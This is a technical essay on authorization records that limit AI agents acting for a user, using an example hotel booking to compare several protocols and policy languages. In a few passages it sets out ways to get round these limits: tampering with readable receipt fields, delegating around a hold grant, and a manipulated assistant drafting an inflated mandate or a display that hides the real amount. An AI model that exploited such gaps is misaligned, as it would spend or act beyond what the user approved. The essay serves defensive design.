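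Most actions have no such field. An assistant authorized to send e-mail until Friday can write a message on Thursday and schedule it for March. The mail service accepts the instruction while the authorization is valid, and nobody checks the authorization again when the message is sent. Zhou and Zhang include queued messages among the actions that can remain pending after their approval no longer holds, for example when a contact changes or someone withdraws permission. A simple rule would let an agent schedule an action only if it takes effect within the authorization period, unless the record explicitly allows a later date.

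### How long the window should be

AP2 recommends authorizing the agent for the shortest period in which it can complete its task. In its example, the open payment mandate lasts one hour, and the agent creates the closed mandate 13 seconds after the open one. An hour is enough for someone who wants an immediate purchase. Ana's assistant has 102 hours, from Monday at 18:00 to Friday at midnight, and covering that period with one-hour mandates would take 102 approvals.

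Kroehl suggests minutes to hours for high-value actions, and the window in his own example lasts eight hours. DRP lets the user choose the receipt's window but limits each working session to 25 hours by default. A second limit leads to the same number. Every session starts with a capacity of 100, loses 0.001 per second even if nothing goes wrong, and must stop at 10:

(100 − 10) / 0.001 = 90,000 seconds = 25 hours

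If the assistant worked in one continuous session from Monday at 18:00, Ana would have to authorize it again on Tuesday at 19:00, even though her receipt did not expire until Friday.

These lengths appear to be judgements rather than experimental results. The small mail test by Yu and colleagues suggests that ending permissions early helps, but it didn't measure how often a person would have to approve something or whether they would read later requests as carefully as the first.

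How long an authorization should last also depends on what else the record limits. If Ana's record allows only one booking of up to €400 at one of three hotels, leaving it open for 102 hours adds little risk. Permission to read her mail has no similar limit, and every extra hour exposes newly arrived messages. That permission should end when the assistant has found the dates, even though the permission to book continues until Friday.

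The issuer can also separate Ana's approval from the record that the assistant presents. She approves the booking once, until Friday, instead of answering 102 requests, and the issuer gives the assistant a new ten-minute record whenever it needs one. If she withdraws her approval on Wednesday, the issuer stops issuing records. However, the issuer's service has to be available whenever the assistant needs to act.

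#### Permissions that people forget

Nothing reminds Ana of the monthly payments for her shared office. If she stops going there in April, the assistant can keep paying €80 a month until the following January. A rule that ends unused permissions wouldn't help, because the assistant uses this one every month. The record would need a date on which Ana herself has to confirm that she still wants the payments, and a summary of what the assistant has spent would help her decide. DRP can signal that a receipt needs renewal, but by default it does so only five minutes before the receipt expires, which is too late for someone who isn't at her screen.

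A permission without an end date is even worse. JWTs don't require one. In *Why does VerifyJWT return success*, a customer found that a token without `exp` passed verification. AP2 also makes `exp` optional. AAE and DRP require an end time, but an issuer could still set it to the year 2099. The trusted surface should therefore set a maximum for each kind of permission and make Ana deliberately choose anything longer.

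## Making every system read the record the same way

Suppose two hotels receive the same authorization record and equivalent booking requests from Ana's assistant, and one accepts while the other refuses. Either one of the hotels has made a mistake, or the record has no single meaning and nobody can say whether Ana authorized the booking.

A verifier's answer can depend on the request *q*, the state *s* and the time *t*. The state covers what the assistant has already done under the record and any outside facts the record refers to. The meaning of a record *r* is then the set of combinations it permits:

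⟦*r*⟧ = { (*q*, *s*, *t*) : *r* permits request *q* in state *s* at time *t* }

A record is unambiguous if every verifier that conforms to the specification computes the same set of permitted actions from it. Ana's set should contain a €380 room on Wednesday with no earlier booking, but not the same room on Sunday or after the assistant has booked one.

Two hotels can agree on this set and still decide differently because they have different information about the state. Hotel B may not know that hotel A has accepted a booking, and clearer wording in the record won't fix that. An unambiguous record can also be wrong. If the issuer wrote €400 per night but Ana meant €400 for the whole stay, every verifier will make the same mistake.

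### Narrowing and combining records

The definition gives "narrower" an exact meaning. A record *r*′ is no broader than *r* if

⟦*r*′⟧ ⊆ ⟦*r*⟧

Under AAE, which can also hold a request pending approval, no combination may get a more permissive verdict from the sub-agent's record than from its parent record.

AAE's comparison of grants can let a delegated record permit more than its parent. Suppose the assistant's record has two grants for refundable rooms. The first holds bookings from €200 to €400 for Ana's approval, and the second allows anything up to €400. A €300 booking meets the first grant's constraints, so the hotel has to wait for Ana. Now the assistant gives a sub-agent a record that contains only the second grant. This record passes Kroehl's comparison because every grant in it has a matching grant in the old one. But he doesn't require the new record to keep the first grant, so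 the sub-agent can book the €300 room without asking. His draft also has a general rule that a delegated record must be no broader than its parent. A verifier that enforced that rule might reject the record, while one that ran only the listed comparisons would accept it.

AP2 uses a sturdier method, in which the verifier checks the final transaction against the constraints from every open mandate in the chain. A sub-agent can't avoid a condition by leaving it out of its own mandate, because the verifier still finds it in the earlier mandate.

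Combining two records that Ana signed separately is less obvious. Say she signs a record for €400 on Monday, has second thoughts, and signs one for €250 on Wednesday. If either record is sufficient, the assistant may do anything in

⟦*r*₁⟧ ∪ ⟦*r*₂⟧

and the second record has changed nothing, because the assistant can go on presenting the first. Ana has to withdraw the first record as well. If the booking needs both records, perhaps because one comes from her employer, the verifier should use the intersection ⟦*r*₁⟧ ∩ ⟦*r*₂⟧, and the limit is €250. The two sets don't reveal which operation applies, so the records or the protocol have to specify it.

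Merging the fields of two records is always wrong. If one record allows hotels up to €400 and another allows flights up to €900, a program that joined the lists of actions and kept the higher limit would allow a €900 hotel, which neither record permits.

### Getting the same bytes

The same JSON data can be written in many forms, each with its own hash, so verifiers can disagree about a record before they interpret any of its fields. To avoid this, they need a canonical form. Most of the agent formats use the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which the IETF published as RFC 8785 in 2020. JCS fixes the order of the fields, the spacing and how each number is written, so `{ "max": 400.0, "currency": "EUR" }` becomes `{"currency":"EUR","max":400}`.

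Some signatures don't need this. An AAE file carries the exact bytes the issuer signed, in encoded form, and the hotel checks the signature against those. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers purchases through shopping platforms, uses both methods. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, ordinary requests can be signed as raw bytes because the recipient checks them immediately, over the same connection. UCP requires JCS for mandates because a mandate may pass through a platform, a shop, a payment processor and a card network, any of which may rewrite the JSON, and someone may have to check it months later.

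The shop's signature in UCP covers the whole checkout except the field that holds the AP2 data. If the hotel adds a field for late arrival and the platform's software drops unknown fields before checking the signature, the check fails. Software therefore has to keep the bytes of unknown fields, even if it ignores their meaning.

#### Letters, numbers and repeated fields

Suppose Ana's list includes a hotel called São Bento. A computer can store "ã" as one character or as an "a" followed by a combining tilde. The two look identical on a screen but have different bytes and different hashes. JCS doesn't convert one form to the other. Nelson's draft requires DRP receipts to use the single character (Unicode NFC) and verifiers to reject anything else, yet it also recommends JCS as a compatible reference for its canonical form. A verifier that relied on a standard JCS library would accept receipts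 that the draft requires it to reject. The simplest protection is to put identifiers such as `hotel-a` in the fields that verifiers compare and use the hotel's name only for display.

Numbers cause a subtler problem in AAE, whose grants accept only integers for amounts, not decimal fractions. If a request gives the amount as `400.0`, Python's standard JSON reader produces a decimal number and JavaScript's produces the integer 400. A Python verifier would refuse the booking, while a JavaScript verifier could accept it. Both would compute the same hash, because JCS writes the number as `400` in either case. To follow the rule, a JavaScript verifier would have to check the original text for a decimal point.

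JSON readers also differ on repeated fields. Given `{"value": 400, "value": 900}`, some use the first value, some use the last and some report an error. Kroehl requires verifiers to reject repeated fields in the message an agent sends to prove it holds its key, but doesn't mention them in the checks for the envelope itself, where a repeated price limit would be more dangerous.

#### Two copies of one receipt

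DRP has a more serious problem. A receipt contains readable fields and an encoded copy of them, `canonicalPayload`. Nelson gives two versions of the signature check. The short version rebuilds the canonical form from the readable fields and checks the signature against that. The detailed version checks the signature against the encoded copy, then reads the scope and time window from the readable fields without comparing them with the copy.

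An operator could exploit this by leaving the encoded copy alone and changing the readable scope from one calendar to all of them. A verifier that followed the short version would find the signature invalid, but one that followed the detailed version would find it valid and apply the altered scope. Verifiers should decode the signed copy and read every field from it.

The draft is also unclear about which bytes go into some of its hashes. For example, the receipt has an optional model commitment field, which contains a hash computed from the model's details and the receipt's hash. If each hash includes the other, neither can be computed. One calculation has to leave out the other hash, but Nelson doesn't specify which.

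Systems that have the same bytes may still accept different kinds of signature. UCP reports that AP2 version 0.2 contradicts itself about the shop's signature on a checkout. One document requires an algorithm that adds randomness to each signature, while another accepts any algorithm if the checkout is unpredictable enough. A hotel that signed a sufficiently unpredictable checkout with Ed25519, which adds no randomness, would satisfy only the second document.

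### Versions and unknown fields

A record may be newer than the software that reads it. In AP2, the `vct` field names the type of mandate and its version, as in `mandate.payment.open.1`. AP2 requires implementations to match the whole string exactly, so software written for version 1 can't treat a version 2 mandate as version 1. This is inconvenient when version 2 only adds an optional field, but older software can't distinguish a harmless addition from a new spending limit.

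Exact matching also makes small mistakes in a specification matter. In a May 2026 copy of AP2's *Payment Mandate* page, the text requires `mandate.payment.1`, but the schema requires `mandate.payment`. A program written from the text and one written from the schema would have rejected each other's mandates.

UCP has the hotel and the platform compare versions before they start. Each publishes the capabilities it supports, and they use the ones both support. If these include AP2 mandates, neither side can go back to an ordinary checkout in that session. This works well for the checkout, but it doesn't help with a mandate that Ana signed on Monday, before anyone knew which hotel would read it.

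AP2 requires refusal when a constraint is unknown, while AAE lets the issuer choose. A verifier may ignore a constraint it doesn't recognize only if the record marks it `required: false`, and a constraint with no mark counts as required. This default matters because an issuer who forgets the mark gets a refusal at worst.

But verifiers can, by design, treat a constraint marked `required: false` in two different ways. Kroehl's sample marks a limit of ten actions an hour this way. A verifier that recognizes rate limits must enforce it, but one that doesn't may let the agent act a hundred times an hour and still conform. The mark is reasonable for a preference, but an issuer shouldn't use it for a limit that Ana relies on.

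Other drafts leave more to the programmer. A proposal on the IETF's site that connects AP2 to a settlement system called VCAP has implementations "reject or ignore" binding assumptions they don't recognize, so two conforming programs could do opposite things with the same record.

In DRP, the gap affects Ana's price limit. The JSON schema at the end of Nelson's draft lets each permitted action have an optional `constraints` object with any contents, but none of the fifteen checks in the verification algorithm evaluates it. If Ana's receipt put the €400 limit there, one verifier could run every check and still accept a €900 booking, while another, written by a more cautious programmer, might reject it using a price check that the draft doesn't describe. The draft's sample receipt also doesn't conform to the schema, because it omits the version number required in the scope.

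### When a permission and a prohibition conflict

Suppose Ana's record permits hotel bookings up to €400 and prohibits prepaid rates. The assistant finds a prepaid room for €300, and both rules apply.

XACML, an access-control language from the standards body OASIS, requires the policy's author to choose how conflicts between rules are resolved. Version 3.0, from 2013, offers several "combining algorithms" for this. The table shows the results of five of them for the prepaid room and for a spa treatment, which neither rule mentions, if the permission comes first in the policy.

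| Combining algorithm | Prepaid room, €300 | Spa treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Not applicable |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Not applicable |
| First-applicable | Permit | Not applicable |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit |

"Not applicable" leaves the decision to the system that asked, so one hotel might sell the treatment and another might refuse. For an agent's record, the sensible result is to deny both requests, but none of these algorithms does that alone. Denying both requires deny-overrides and a rule that refuses any request nobody has permitted.

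AAE and DRP both work this way, so an issuer doesn't have to choose. Fixing the rule in the format is better than making it a setting, because a hotel could read Ana's two rules correctly but miss the setting that decides between them. The fixed rule also makes the order of the rules irrelevant, at least for prohibitions. The order of "allow" and "hold" grants still matters in AAE, and JCS preserves it because it sorts field names but not lists.

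### The prohibition `deny:write:*`

Systems that agree that prohibitions override permissions must also agree on what each prohibition covers. Nelson describes DRP's default prohibitions, such as `deny:write:*`, as exempting resources on the allowed list, but the strings don't contain that exemption. Whether a request is allowed therefore depends on the verification algorithm.

The algorithm first checks whether the requested action is among the allowed ones. It then checks the prohibitions and refuses the action if any of them match, without rechecking the allowed list. This is consistent with the draft's definition of the string format, in which `deny:write:*` prohibits "all write operations on all resources".

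Nelson's sample receipt shows the effect. It permits an agent to read e-mail and write to a calendar, and the operator instructs the agent to summarize unread messages and add meeting summaries to the calendar. The receipt also contains the default prohibitions.

| Request | Following the algorithm | With the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Read an e-mail | Permitted | Permitted |
| Add a summary to the calendar | Refused | Permitted |
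| Delete a meeting | Refused | Refused |

A verifier that follows the algorithm lets the agent do only half of its job. The sample suggests Nelson intended the exemption, but with it the default has almost no effect, because the algorithm already refuses every action that isn't on the allowed list.

Combined with another loose passage, the exemption could even let the agent write e-mail when it has permission only to read it. The exemption applies to "resources" on the list, and e-mail is on the list, although only for reading. The default would therefore not stop the agent from writing e-mail, so the check of allowed actions would have to. But the pseudocode for that check looks up only the operation, not the resource. Because the agent may write to the calendar, a program that looked for "write" would find it and allow the e-mail too.

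A conforming verifier should probably refuse the calendar entry, since the algorithm and the string format agree and only the description differs. Refusing by mistake is also safer than allowing by mistake. However, operators whose agents stop working are likely to remove the prohibitions altogether. Another sample in the same draft handles the same two permissions better. It replaces `deny:write:*` with `deny:write:email`, which means the same thing on either reading.

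Nelson reports 1,305 passing tests for his own implementation. Those tests can show that his program does what he expects, but not that a second programmer would read the string the same way.

### A language with three kinds of constraint

AAE's answer to this problem is to allow very little. A constraint in a grant has one of three types:

- `exact`: the field contains exactly this text.
- `enum`: the field contains one of these texts.
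- `range`: the field contains an integer between two limits, including the limits themselves.

A verifier must treat any other type of constraint as failed. A constraint can't use a clock, a counter or stored information, so its result depends only on the record and the request. It also can't do arithmetic or compare two fields, so the issuer can write "at most €400 in total" but not "at most €130 times the number of nights".

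With so few possibilities, Kroehl can require more than the same answer from everyone. Each verdict comes with a trace that lists the checks the verifier made. If the assistant asks for a room at €410, the trace contains this entry, in cents:

```json
{
  "predicate": "range",
  "field": "total_cents",
  "value": 41000,
  "bound": { "lo": 0, "hi": 40000 },
  "result": "FAIL"
}
```

The verifier puts the trace into a "core" with the verdict, the number of the grant that decided the matter, and hashes of the record, the request and the action. It then computes

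core digest = SHA-256(tag ‖ JCS(core))

If Ana disputes a decision in February, an auditor can repeat the evaluation on the same record and request, then compare digests. The digest leaves out explanations written for people, since two programs would word them differently.

Kroehl published 26 test cases with the expected verdicts and digests. A second implementation, written separately, reproduced all of them. Each test also runs with the fields in reverse order, to detect programs that skip the canonical form. This is better evidence than most of these drafts offer, but the tests cover only grants, verdicts and later approvals, not delegation, withdrawal or the agent's proof that it holds its key.

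The draft's text alone is probably not enough to reproduce a digest. It doesn't give a value for the core's version field or list the names of some general checks that the trace must include, such as whether the record was present. It also doesn't specify whether a verifier checks a grant's remaining constraints after one fails. If one program stops and another continues, both refuse the room, but their traces and digests differ. A programmer has to work out the missing details from the test cases.

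The trace shows Ana's limits in readable form, so a hotel that refused €410 would hold a record showing that she would pay €400. AP2 can keep that figure from the hotel. Kroehl acknowledges the disclosure and explains that nobody could recompute the verdict without the values.

Even this small language needs size limits. Every verifier must support at least 256 grants with 64 constraints each and lists of 512 values, so one request could require 256 × 64 × 512 = 8,388,608 text comparisons. A verifier may refuse anything larger. Two hotels could therefore give different answers to a record with 300 grants, but only because one refuses to evaluate it.

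### General policy languages

Ana might reasonably want a condition that AAE can't express, such as "any refundable room in Lisbon whose price per night is no more than the conference hotel's". General policy languages can express it, but they also create more ways for systems to interpret the same record differently.

#### Rego

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for making access decisions. It can do arithmetic, search through lists and call functions. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes Rego policies the main form of permission for agents and attaches them to OAuth tokens.

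The example token contains a web address for the policy and the name of the rule to run, but not the policy itself or a hash of its text. The token's signature therefore covers the address but not the policy text, so whoever controls the server can change the policy without invalidating the signature. A hotel that fetched the policy on Tuesday and another that fetched it on Thursday could apply different rules to the same token. Adding a hash of the policy text to the token would let the hotels detect the change.

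The example also doesn't identify the version of Rego. Open Policy Agent 1.0, released in December 2024, made the word `if` compulsory in rules like the one for the $50 shopping cart. An earlier draft by some of the same people writes that rule without `if`, so current versions reject it unless someone turns on compatibility with the old syntax. Rego can also read the clock and fetch data from the internet, so the same policy and request can give different answers at different times.

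The framework can be read in two ways when a token has both an OAuth scope and a policy. Liu and colleagues write that the policy takes precedence, but also that the scope is an outer boundary. Suppose the scope is "read" and the policy lets the agent add items to a cart. The shop should let the agent add an item if the policy takes precedence, but refuse if the scope is a boundary.

#### Cedar

Amazon released Cedar as open source in 2023. It is more restrictive than Rego, with no loops and no access to the network or the clock. A Cedar policy for Ana could be:

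```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"travel-assistant",
  action == Action::"book",
  resource is HotelRoom
) when {
  resource.city == "Lisbon" &&
  resource.refundable &&
  context.total_cents <= 40000
};
```

The assistant doesn't need a list of hotels in advance, but someone, usually the hotel, has to tell the verifier whether a room is refundable.

Cedar denies any request that no policy permits, and a "forbid" policy always overrides a "permit" policy. But if evaluating a policy causes an error, Cedar skips that policy. For example, a policy that forbids prepaid rates would cause an error if the request didn't include the rate, and the booking could then go through. Cedar's tools can find most such errors beforehand if the author supplies a schema that describes the possible requests. A hotel that receives policies from strangers should require that check.

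#### ODRL

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) comes from digital content licensing, and W3C made it a standard in 2018. It can express permissions, prohibitions and duties. In ODRL, Ana could permit the booking on condition that the assistant e-mails her the confirmation within an hour, a condition that neither AAE nor Cedar can express. But the hotel has to decide before that hour begins, so it can't know whether the assistant will send the e-mail.

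ODRL lets a policy's author choose whether permissions or prohibitions take precedence when they conflict. If the author doesn't choose, a conflict makes the whole policy invalid. The standard explains in prose how to evaluate a policy, and a community group began work on formal semantics only later. Until implementers share such semantics, two ODRL programs can evaluate the same policy differently without either being clearly wrong.

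### When two policies can't be compared

Evaluating a single request is fairly easy in all of these languages. Comparing two policies is harder because the answer has to hold for every possible request. A verifier has to make this comparison whenever an agent passes on part of its authority.

If each record has one list of conditions that must all hold, and each condition concerns a different field, the verifier can compare the records field by field, as it does under AAE's basic narrowing rules.

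The comparison becomes harder when a policy offers alternatives. Suppose the assistant's record has one grant for €0 to €200 and another for €201 to €400, and it gives a sub-agent a grant for €100 to €300. The original grants cover the new one together, but neither does alone. AAE requires a single grant that covers the new one, so the verifier rejects a harmless record. This strict rule keeps the check quick, because a verifier that considered all combinations of *n* yes-or-no conditions might have to examine 2ⁿ cases, or more than a billion for 30 conditions.

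Cedar's tools compare two sets of policies by translating them into logical formulas. A solver then searches for a request that the first set permits and the second refuses. If it finds none, the first set is no broader than the second. These searches can take exponentially long in the worst case, but solvers work well on many practical policies.

Whether one Rego policy is a subset of another is undecidable in general, which means that no program can answer correctly for every pair of policies. A Rego evaluation always ends if outside calls do, because the language doesn't allow recursion. But a policy can search lists of any length and test that something is absent, which makes it undecidable even whether a policy ever permits anything. Liu and colleagues nevertheless have the authorization server check that a delegated policy is a subset of the original. In practice the server would have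 to accept only policies built from a few templates, or refuse any policy it can't prove is a subset. Evaluating the request against both policies, as AP2 does with its mandates, would avoid the comparison.

DRP compares lists of actions, and the result depends on which resources the verifier has listed. Nelson requires the sub-agent to have strictly fewer actions than its parent, and the verifier must first replace every asterisk with the full list of matching actions. Suppose the assistant may `read:*` and gives a sub-agent permission to read e-mail and the calendar. If the verifier lists only those two resources, the sub-agent has the same actions as its parent, and the verifier rejects the receipt. If it also lists contacts, the sub-agent has fewer actions than its parent, and the verifier accepts the receipt. The strict rule also has the odd effect of preventing an agent from passing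 on the same actions for a shorter time.

### Ana's complete record

By Monday evening Ana has answered the assistant's questions, and it has found three suitable hotels. Here is her record in AAE, without the two header fields that are the same in every envelope:

```json
{
  "id": "urn:uuid:<record number>",
  "issuer": "did:example:ana",
  "credentialSubject": {
    "id": "did:example:travel-assistant",
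    "aae": {
      "mandate": {
        "actions": ["book"],
        "principal_did": "did:example:ana",
        "grants": [{
          "action_binding": "sha256:<hash for a refundable room>",
          "type_fields": ["verb", "object", "rate"],
          "disposition": "allow",
          "constraints": [
            { "type": "enum", "field": "hotel", "values": ["A", "B", "C"] },
            { "type": "exact", "field": "check_in", "value": "2026-12-14" },
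            { "type": "exact", "field": "check_out", "value": "2026-12-17" },
            { "type": "exact", "field": "payment", "value": "on-arrival" },
            { "type": "exact", "field": "currency", "value": "EUR" },
            { "type": "range", "field": "total_cents", "lo": 0, "hi": 40000 }
          ] }] },
      "constraints": {
        "max_transaction_value": { "value": 400, "currency": "EUR" } },
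      "validity": {
        "not_before": "2026-12-07T23:00:00Z",
        "not_after": "2026-12-12T05:00:00Z",
        "single_use": true } } }
}
```

Ana signs the record herself. The record has no delegation policy, so the assistant can't pass the authority on. The €400 appears twice because AAE keeps a record's general constraints separate from the constraints in a grant, and only those in a grant have to be integers. Permission to read her mail belongs in another record, because the assistant would otherwise use up this one by opening the first message.

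On Wednesday afternoon the assistant sends hotel A this request:

```json
{
  "action": { "verb": "book", "object": "hotel-room", "rate": "refundable" },
  "hotel": "A",
  "check_in": "2026-12-14",
  "check_out": "2026-12-17",
  "payment": "on-arrival",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "total_cents": 38000
}
```

The hotel checks Ana's signature, the time and the assistant's key, and checks that nobody has used the record there before. The hash of the action matches the grant, and the booking meets all six constraints in the grant and the general limit of €400, so the hotel accepts it.

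If the price had been €410, the request would have contained 41000. The range constraint would have failed, so every conforming verifier would have rejected the request.

Now suppose the room costs €392 and the hotel also collects €12 in city tax at the desk. One hotel's software enters the price of the room, 39200, as the total and accepts. Another's enters the amount Ana will pay, 40400, and refuses. Both readings are reasonable, since the record doesn't specify whether the total includes the city tax.

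AAE guarantees identical verdicts only when verifiers evaluate the same request, and here the two verifiers have turned the same booking into different requests. A published travel vocabulary could fix this by defining `total_cents` as everything the guest has to pay for the stay, including taxes. If Ana's record named that version of the vocabulary and verifiers had to apply it, both hotels would enter 40400 and refuse the booking.

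## Turning a person's words into a record

A published vocabulary can stop two hotels from disagreeing about city tax, but a record that uses it can still misstate what Ana wanted. Her record from Monday evening is accurate only because she answered the assistant's questions.

Four steps lead from her sentence to a signed record:

| Step | What happens | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | The assistant works out what Ana wants | It takes €400 as a nightly limit |
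| Drafting | It writes the fields | It enters 400 in a field that counts cents |
| Display | A screen shows Ana the draft | The screen shows "Hotel, €400" without "per night" |
| Approval | Ana accepts or refuses | She taps "Allow" without reading |

A later step can reveal an earlier mistake, for example if Ana sees "€400 per night" on the screen and corrects it. When her words support both readings, only she can make that correction.

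### From "something cheap" to a rule

The $50 shopping rule comes from a March 2026 draft on agent operations by Liu and colleagues. In their example, a shopper tells an agent, "Add something cheap to cart on Nov 11 night." The agent drafts the rule and sends it to an authorization server, which shows the shopper a description and asks for approval.

| | Shopper's words | Text on the screen | Rule |
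|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Add to cart | Add to cart | None |
| Price | "Something cheap" | Items under $50 | Transaction amount of at most 50.0 |
| Time | 11 November, at night | During the promotion, until 23:59 | None |

The shopper can see that "cheap" has become $50, and can object. Differences between the text on the screen and the rule are harder to notice. Two items at $30 each match the text but break the rule if they are bought in one $60 transaction. An item at exactly $50 satisfies the rule but not the text. The rule also has no time condition. The sample token does expire at 23:59, but in UTC, which is 07:59 the next morning in Shanghai.

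This is only an illustration in a draft, but its writers were describing how to turn a person's intention into a policy. Programmers who are less interested in that problem will probably make similar mistakes.

An assistant can avoid some guesses by asking the user. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece by a product manager, an employee asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. Because her request describes an outcome rather than a permission, the system looks up her account and the dashboard's identifier. If two dashboards match, it asks her to choose.

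Ana's sentence left about seven questions open, and answering them all might take her as long as booking the room herself. The assistant can shorten the list by searching first. If every suitable room costs less than €130 a night, three nights cost less than €390, which is within budget whether €400 is the limit per night or for the whole stay. The assistant can then record the narrower limit, €400 for the stay, without asking.

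Another approach is to sort requests into templates such as "hotel booking", each with fixed fields. The agent would still have to choose the template. The blog post *The Mission Shaping Problem* compares this with how browsers sorted websites into security zones. A browser only had to match an address against a pattern, whereas an agent has to interpret open-ended language.

### How accurately models translate rules

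Most experiments on translation use rules that organizations have written for their staff, such as "doctors may read patient records". These rules are easier to translate than Ana's sentence because someone has already decided what the rule should be.

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) reports the most detailed of the 2026 experiments, which used 714 sentences from four public datasets. For each sentence, a language model filled in a template with who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. A grammar kept the model's output within the template, and an ordinary program converted that output into a policy. The program could convert every output produced with the grammar and 95.5% of those produced without it.

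A policy can be valid in form and still have the wrong meaning. For example, a sentence might let someone see only a patient's medical identifier, while the resulting rule gives access to the whole record. When the researchers planted such errors in an earlier system's output, its structural tests caught only 9.2% of them. Their new system therefore writes each rule back as an English sentence and asks a model, in a separate call, whether the original sentence states that rule.

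Habib and colleagues judged the outputs without knowing which system had produced them and found 95.7% faithful to the original sentences. The other 31 had errors. The back-translation check flagged 10.5% of all sentences for human review, including 26 of the 31 with errors. A reviewer would therefore read about 75 sentences, roughly three for each error found, and miss five errors.

Only 30% to 64% of the outputs, depending on the dataset, exactly matched a human annotator's rules. Many of the others were correct but worded differently. An auditor therefore can't test Ana's record by translating her sentence again and looking for identical fields.

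Even a faithful translation may lose information when it reaches the system that enforces it. The policy engine in this experiment can't check conditions, so the normal export keeps them only as comments. A permission that should apply only under a condition then always applies. The experiment also included a stricter export that leaves out such permissions, which is safer but results in some legitimate requests being refused.

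*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) translates rules into Rego and generates its own tests. Of the policies it accepted, 95.3% compiled. They passed 82.2% of the positive tests, which check that a policy permits what it should, and 98.9% of the negative tests, which check that it refuses the rest. This suggests that most mistakes were wrongful refusals, but a policy that refused everything would also pass every negative test. The same pipeline writes the policies and the tests, so it could misread a rule the same way in both.

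*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) warns that a model prompted directly may produce no policy at all for a complex or ambiguous rule. A missing prohibition, such as "never book a prepaid rate", is more dangerous than a missing permission because it lets the agent do something the person forbade, rather than preventing it from doing something the person allowed.

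Help-desk requests are closer to what Ana wrote. In *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026), models turned such requests into policy changes with 24.2% to 96.9% accuracy, depending on the model. Several models were nearly perfect on simple requests that needed no context, but accuracy fell as the wording became more abstract. The test included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which newer models have replaced, so the best results may now be higher.

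These experiments mostly compare a policy with a sentence rather than with what the sentence's writer meant. A nightly limit and a limit for the whole stay could both count as faithful to Ana's sentence. Better translation would reduce drafting errors, but Ana would still have to say which limit she meant.

### Drafting from what the agent does

DRP's "scope discovery" starts from the agent's behavior instead of the person's description. Nelson argues that people can't set a sensible scope before seeing what an agent does. They either grant too much to avoid interruptions, or grant too little and then approve ever broader requests out of frustration.

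The protocol therefore runs the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where nothing it does has real effects:

1. The agent attempts the task. Software intercepts each operation and returns invented data in the expected format, so that the agent continues.
2. The software lists the operations it observed, without duplicates, as a draft scope. It also writes a plain-language summary and flags risks, including payments, deletions, messages to outsiders and any operation the agent called more than 50 times.
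3. The user or the operator reviews the summary and adds or removes permissions.
4. The approved scope goes into a receipt, and the user signs it. The receipt also records how many operations the software observed, which risks it flagged and whether the run timed out.

This makes the scope more realistic. If Ana's assistant reads mail but never sends any, the draft contains no permission to send. If a new version starts sending mail, the change will show up in the next sandbox run, before Ana approves anything.

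However, the draft shows what the agent did, not what the task required. Suppose the assistant finds the conference dates by opening all 20,000 of Ana's messages. The software flags the number of calls but removes duplicates, so the draft contains a single permission to read e-mail. An assistant that opened three messages would get the same permission.

A bad habit can thus become an approved permission. An operator that wants broad access also has a reason to build an agent that tries everything in the sandbox. Hiding actions in the sandbox is less useful, because the agent would not have permission to take them later.

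A sandbox run can also miss steps that the agent will need. If the invented hotel always has a free room but the real one is full on Wednesday, the assistant will have to ask Ana for a micro-receipt. Sandbox bookings can't reveal that she wants to spend at most €400, so she still has to set the price limit herself.

Nelson also describes a "guided mode" for operators who trust their agent's observed behavior. In a single call, this mode observes the agent, drafts the scope, approves it and finalizes the receipt. This conflicts with his own signing procedure, in which the user reviews the scope before signing. It would also authorize what the agent was observed doing without anyone having decided that it is acceptable.

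### A new policy for each task

In some systems, a model writes a policy for each task before the agent starts. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) argue in *Contextual Agent Security* that fixed policies can't cover everything a general assistant does. Whether it should delete an e-mail, for instance, depends on the e-mail's content, whether the mailbox is for work or private use, and whether the user wants to clear out junk or remove sensitive messages. Their framework, Conseca, generates a policy that a person can check, and ordinary code then compares every proposed action with it. Progent (2025) similarly checks each tool call and its arguments against rules that a person or a model can write.

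Conseca's policy generator receives only trusted context. In Ana's case, that could be her request and her settings, but not the hotels' websites. Hidden instructions on a hotel's page may mislead the assistant but can't change the policy. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), this design assumes that the generator itself is safe, and a manipulated agent could still reach a harmful goal through steps that each look harmless.

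Separating the drafter from the agent still seems worthwhile, because an attack on the agent then doesn't automatically compromise the agent's limits. But the drafter knows only what Ana told it, so it could misread her.

### The screen between the draft and the signature

In AP2, the assistant drafts the mandate that will limit its own actions. This is convenient because the assistant has searched for rooms and already has the hotels' identifiers. But it has also read web pages written by strangers. If one of those pages has manipulated it, the assistant could draft a mandate with a ceiling of €4,000 and tell Ana in the chat that she is approving €400.

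Ana therefore has to approve the mandate on a trusted surface that the assistant doesn't control. The surface shows her the fields she is about to authorize, so she doesn't have to rely on the assistant's account of them.

AP2's sample request shows how this could fail. The agent sends the surface two objects, one that defines what the user sees and one that contains the mandates. Decoded and shortened, a request for Ana's approval of a finished booking could look like this:

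```json
[
  {
    "type": "payment_card",
    "merchant_name": "Hotel A",
    "amount": "EUR 380.00"
  },
  {
    "type": "delegate",
    "delegate_payload": [{
      "vct": "mandate.payment.1",
      "payee": { "name": "Hotel A" },
      "payment_amount": { "amount": 83000, "currency": "EUR" }
    }]
  }
]
```

If the surface displayed the first object, Ana would see €380 and sign for €830. AP2 requires the surface to show the mandate's content, but its description of this request includes no instruction to compare the two objects. It would be safer for the surface to ignore the agent's display text and generate the screen from the mandate with fixed templates.

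The sample in AP2 shows a single purchase with one price. Ana's open mandate is harder to display because it covers three hotels, a price ceiling and an earliest payment date. A list of these fields would be accurate but easy to misread, so the screen could also show the most the mandate lets the assistant spend. If the assistant had mistaken €400 for a nightly limit, Ana would be much more likely to notice the error from "up to €1,200 in total" than from "€400 per night".

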